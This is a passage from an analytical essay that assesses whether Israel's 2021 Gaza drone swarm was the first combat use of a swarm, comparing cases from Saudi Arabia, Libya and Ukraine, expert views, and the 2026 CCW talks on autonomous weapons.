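This evidence is also limited, because soldiers' rifles fire the same 5.56 mm rounds, and a child who is bending or lying down could have a steep wound from a shot fired near the ground. The case for quadcopters therefore depends heavily on the witnesses. But Syed and colleagues could compare the witnesses' accounts with the wounds, because the drones they studied carried guns. If the 2021 swarm only watched and passed on what it saw, it would have left no such trace on the people who died, and investigators would need the IDF's flight and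 strike records to establish its role.

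## Expert judgments on whether it was a first and a precedent

Outside experts had only a few published accounts to judge from, and they disagreed about whether Israel's use of the swarm was a first and how much it mattered.

Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drones and terrorism, was the most confident that this was a first. He wrote in Defense One on 7 July 2021, in *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone*, that Israel was the first in the world to use "a true drone swarm" in combat. He used the term only for drones that communicate and decide together where to go and what to do. In a later handbook chapter, *Swarming Drones*, he again named Israel as the first state to use one in combat.

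Tal Inbar was less sure. In the Times of Israel article, which the drone news site UAS Vision reposted, he called the swarm a significant milestone but said it was unclear whether these were the first swarm attacks in the world. He said only that this was "one of the first times that Israel, officially, is acknowledging it". His caution is sensible, because armies don't always announce new weapons and an earlier swarm attack may have gone unreported.

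Kallenborn's use of "true" is harder to defend than his use of "first". He wrote that a small number of drones seemed to have coordinated their searches, and that nothing in the reporting suggested a particularly sophisticated capability. He gave no example of the drones making a collective decision. *Swarm Talk*, an article excerpted by the French site NAE, gives no such example either. It calls the event a true drone swarm while acknowledging that not much is known about it.

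Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* sets a different threshold, treating a swarm as more than a mass launch if no human steers it continuously and it can identify targets by itself. The Gaza drones may have met the first condition. The second is doubtful, because it is unclear from the published accounts whether software on the drones recognised a rocket launch, or an operator or the command network did so from their video.

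### Other combat cases

Few attacks before May 2021 are serious candidates for the first use of a drone swarm in combat. The best known is the September 2019 attack on Saudi oil sites, which The Jerusalem Post attributes to Iran. The drones and cruise missiles apparently evaded Saudi radar and air defences, but they could have done so by following pre-set routes, without exchanging information. Inbar did not count the attack as a swarm. Turkey's drones in Syria in 2020 don't qualify either, because they were remotely controlled.

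Libya is a more complicated case. The weapon in question is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. *Robots tueurs* (Brabant, 2021), a report for the Brussels peace research institute GRIP, quotes a UN panel of experts, which wrote in March 2021 that combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The "or" leaves open which of them did so. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator. The passage describes this programming but does not identify a particular attack in which software chose the victim.

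The chief executive of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said the drone could not choose a target and attack unless an operator pressed the button, and that the operator could cancel the attack at any time before impact. But Brabant points out that STM's own 2018 video advertised both an autonomous and a manual mode, so the company either overstated the drone's autonomy in 2018 or understated it in 2021. This dispute is about autonomy, not swarming. The panel's passage does not describe the drones coordinating, so Libya is not a rival candidate for the first use of a swarm.

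Ukraine's swarms came later, but there is better evidence that they coordinated, because reports describe software setting the order of attack. Press reports in September 2025 called this the first known *routine* use of swarms in combat, which is compatible with earlier, occasional use by Israel. But anyone who requires a documented example of drones dividing up a task would have good reason to start the history of combat swarms in Ukraine.

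The most extreme case is an unconfirmed report that ten Ukrainian drones attacked on their own in a test in 2024. Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, wrote in Small Wars Journal that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people. Those who think the UN panel described such an attack in Libya would disagree. Ukraine officially says it has no such systems in service, and Mako doubts it will ever confirm the test. Drones that cut their data link may also leave outsiders few operator logs or video recordings to check.

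| Case | Did the drones coordinate? | Who chose the targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi oil sites, 2019 | No sign of it | People, probably before launch |
| Turkish strikes in Syria, 2020 | No | Remote operators |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, reported in 2021 | Not reported | Disputed between the UN panel and the manufacturer |
| Gaza, May 2021 | Probably, but without documented examples | People at a command post |
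| Ukraine, ten drones, 2024 (unconfirmed) | Reportedly | Reportedly software |
| Ukraine, small armed groups, reported in 2025 | Yes, in the order and timing of attacks | A human operator |

On this comparison, Israel's was the first publicly known combat use of something that could reasonably pass for a swarm. The system can't reasonably be called the first autonomous weapon, even if the table is wrong about who chose the targets in Gaza, because weapons such as the Phalanx gun were in service long before.

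### Kallenborn's warning

Kallenborn was worried about the Gaza swarm's successors and did not present the swarm itself as especially dangerous. He expected later swarms to combine drones of different sizes, sensors and weapons. One drone might fire bullets while another sprayed a chemical agent, and the swarm might reorganise itself after losing some of its drones.

Kallenborn also expected swarms to spread quickly. By his count, China, France, India, Spain, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States had unveiled or tested new swarm programmes in the previous year. In 2016 the US Defense Department had released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets, and the drones gathered into formations, crossed a test range and regrouped. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had designed the system, and Kallenborn concluded that swarms would soon appear in conflict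 zones across the world if students could make them.

That conclusion is hasty, because designing a swarm at one of the world's best engineering schools is much easier than building and replacing hundreds of drones during a war. Kallenborn himself acknowledges in his handbook chapter that sustaining swarms requires a strong industrial base.

The objection is weaker against his worry about terrorists, who might need a swarm to work only once. Armed groups already had some of the equipment. During the May fighting, Hamas released footage of what looked like new "suicide drones", according to *Drones add little to rocket filled Israel Palestine skies*, a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article reposted by Counter-IED Report. Such a group would still need to make its drones work together.

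Kallenborn thought defences were badly prepared, because existing sensors might not cope with several drones at once and interceptors could run out or fire too slowly. He cited a 2012 simulation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, in which eight drones attacked a destroyer and four hit it, and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan's drones helped bring about a rapid Armenian surrender. Both examples are good evidence that drones are dangerous in numbers. But Kallenborn did not say that the drones coordinated in either case, so the examples don't show how much more dangerous a swarm would be than the same number of drones flown separately.

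Kallenborn's last worry was the loss of human control. In a 2008 study he cited, one operator could handle only four drones before the mission suffered significantly. Swarm software raises this limit because the drones can avoid collisions and divide the work themselves. StrategyPage wrote that the Israeli system let one person direct dozens of quadcopters or more. Kallenborn imagined swarms of a thousand or even a million drones and thought no human could plausibly have meaningful control over them.

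Arithmetic supports him, at least for a swarm that finds targets quickly. If each of 1,000 drones found one possible target an hour, one person checking them all would have 3.6 seconds per target. A hundred people would each have six minutes per target, but an army that bought a swarm to save on operators may not want to hire that many. If the army lets the software decide instead, it has to accept the software's mistakes. Kallenborn noted that changing a single pixel can make an image-recognition system mistake a stealth bomber for a dog.

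He proposed that the United States lead a discussion of whether swarms need their own norms or treaty. He thought the great powers were unlikely to accept a broad ban on autonomous weapons, but that narrow limits on the riskiest kinds, such as swarms that target people, might appeal to them more, especially if those weapons threatened them without helping them.

Armies should also develop cheap defences that recharge quickly and can hit many targets at once, place them around sites such as airports, and share them with allies at risk. To keep swarms from terrorist groups, states could extend UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which aims to stop such groups from acquiring chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Police could watch for unusually large purchases of drones.

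In the same article, Kallenborn wrote that there was "no indication the swarm made autonomous decisions on who to kill", despite some media reports. A treaty banning autonomous weapons would therefore probably not cover it. He left open whether states should ban a small swarm under human control. The article's subheading, which refers to "future weapons already being used to kill", could easily lead readers to think the swarm did make those decisions.

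### Frantzman's more sceptical view

Seth Frantzman, an analyst at The Jerusalem Post, thought Israel had used networked tools in Gaza, not "killer robots". He also doubted that success there would carry over to other wars, because Israel had complete control of the airspace and apparently faced little electronic warfare. StrategyPage called Gaza an ideal place for a quadcopter swarm because it is only 41 kilometres long and about ten kilometres wide for most of its length.

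This limitation is serious because drones that coordinate by radio can lose contact with one another if an enemy jams the signal, and Hamas was much less able to do that than a modern army would be. Kallenborn later listed vulnerability to "information countermeasures" among the weaknesses of swarms, so the two men largely agree on this point.

Frantzman suggested that Gaza, together with Libya and the attack on Saudi Arabia, might later look like a precursor to the next big war driven by AI. Kallenborn differed from him mainly in wanting governments to agree on rules and defences before large swarms arrived. Frantzman was more interested in how the technology would mature and which countries and armed groups in the region would have it.

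Frantzman's description fits the published facts about Gaza better. But Kallenborn's warning depends little on those facts, because most of his evidence came from American tests, simulations and other wars. Although Gaza prompted his article, he could have written nearly the same one in 2020.

### Did Gaza set a precedent?

The Gaza swarm set a precedent only if it changed what other people did or argued. Its clearest influence was on campaigners. In July 2021, Ceasefire.ca's *Swarming military drones bring new urgency to push for killer robot ban* quoted Kallenborn's article at length and called on Canada to champion a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. But on 4 June, before the swarm became public, the Canadian group behind the piece had already called for Canada to support a ban. The ban it wanted would probably not have covered the Gaza swarm, as Kallenborn had explained in his article.

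Brabant, whose institute had joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2020, went further. He listed Gaza among the first three recent conflicts in which armies had used autonomous weapons, and in the same report called the drones a first swarm of autonomous weapons. Yet he also wrote that the degree of human control over selecting and attacking targets was unknown, which left him no basis for classifying the swarm as an autonomous weapon.

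There is less evidence that Gaza changed what armies did. Israel bought more such drones, but other countries had begun their swarm programmes before May 2021. Kallenborn's list of seven national programmes shows this, as does Brabant's account of Russia's September 2020 test of a swarm that combined three drone models. The British Army's 2022 order from Elbit is the best candidate for a direct effect, because success in combat helps to sell weapons. But Britain was already on Kallenborn's list, and the order alone doesn't show whether Gaza influenced the choice of supplier.

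Even in Israel, Gaza does not seem to have become the model for combat swarms. *The Future Battlefield Is Here*, from the Israeli security think tank JISS, urges the country to "establish an independent swarm capability", which is surprising advice if Israel had already pioneered combat swarms. Its case studies are China, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and it takes its main lesson, the importance of learning quickly, from Ukraine. JISS may have in mind something far larger than a few quadcopters over southern Gaza, but that would still suggest that the 2021 swarm was a modest beginning.

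Writing about the Ukrainian report, Mako argued that even disputed or misunderstood claims can influence military doctrine, weapons purchases and diplomacy before the facts are settled. By this reasoning, an army that believed Israel had let a swarm choose its own targets might feel freer to do the same, even if the belief was wrong. This is plausible, but no state is known to have cited Gaza in this way. On the best evidence, Israel's actions support a much narrower precedent, in which networked drones search for targets and people decide what to attack.

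### The CCW after the Seventh Review Conference

The CCW would be the natural place for states to respond to such a precedent. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. States agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The instrument's rules could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

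Most states had wanted more. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries can block a decision. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

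*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text grew weaker overnight. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft no longer promised a treaty but still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the commitment to negotiate and the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

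Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more positive, calling the agreement a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could also be viewed negatively. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the countries resisting binding rules included Israel, the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey. This does not show that Israel was protecting the kind of swarm it flew in 2021, because even a strong treaty built on the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon would not cover a swarm that only searched for launchers. Kallenborn had suggested separate rules for swarms, but the drafts Løvold describes dealt only with autonomous weapons.
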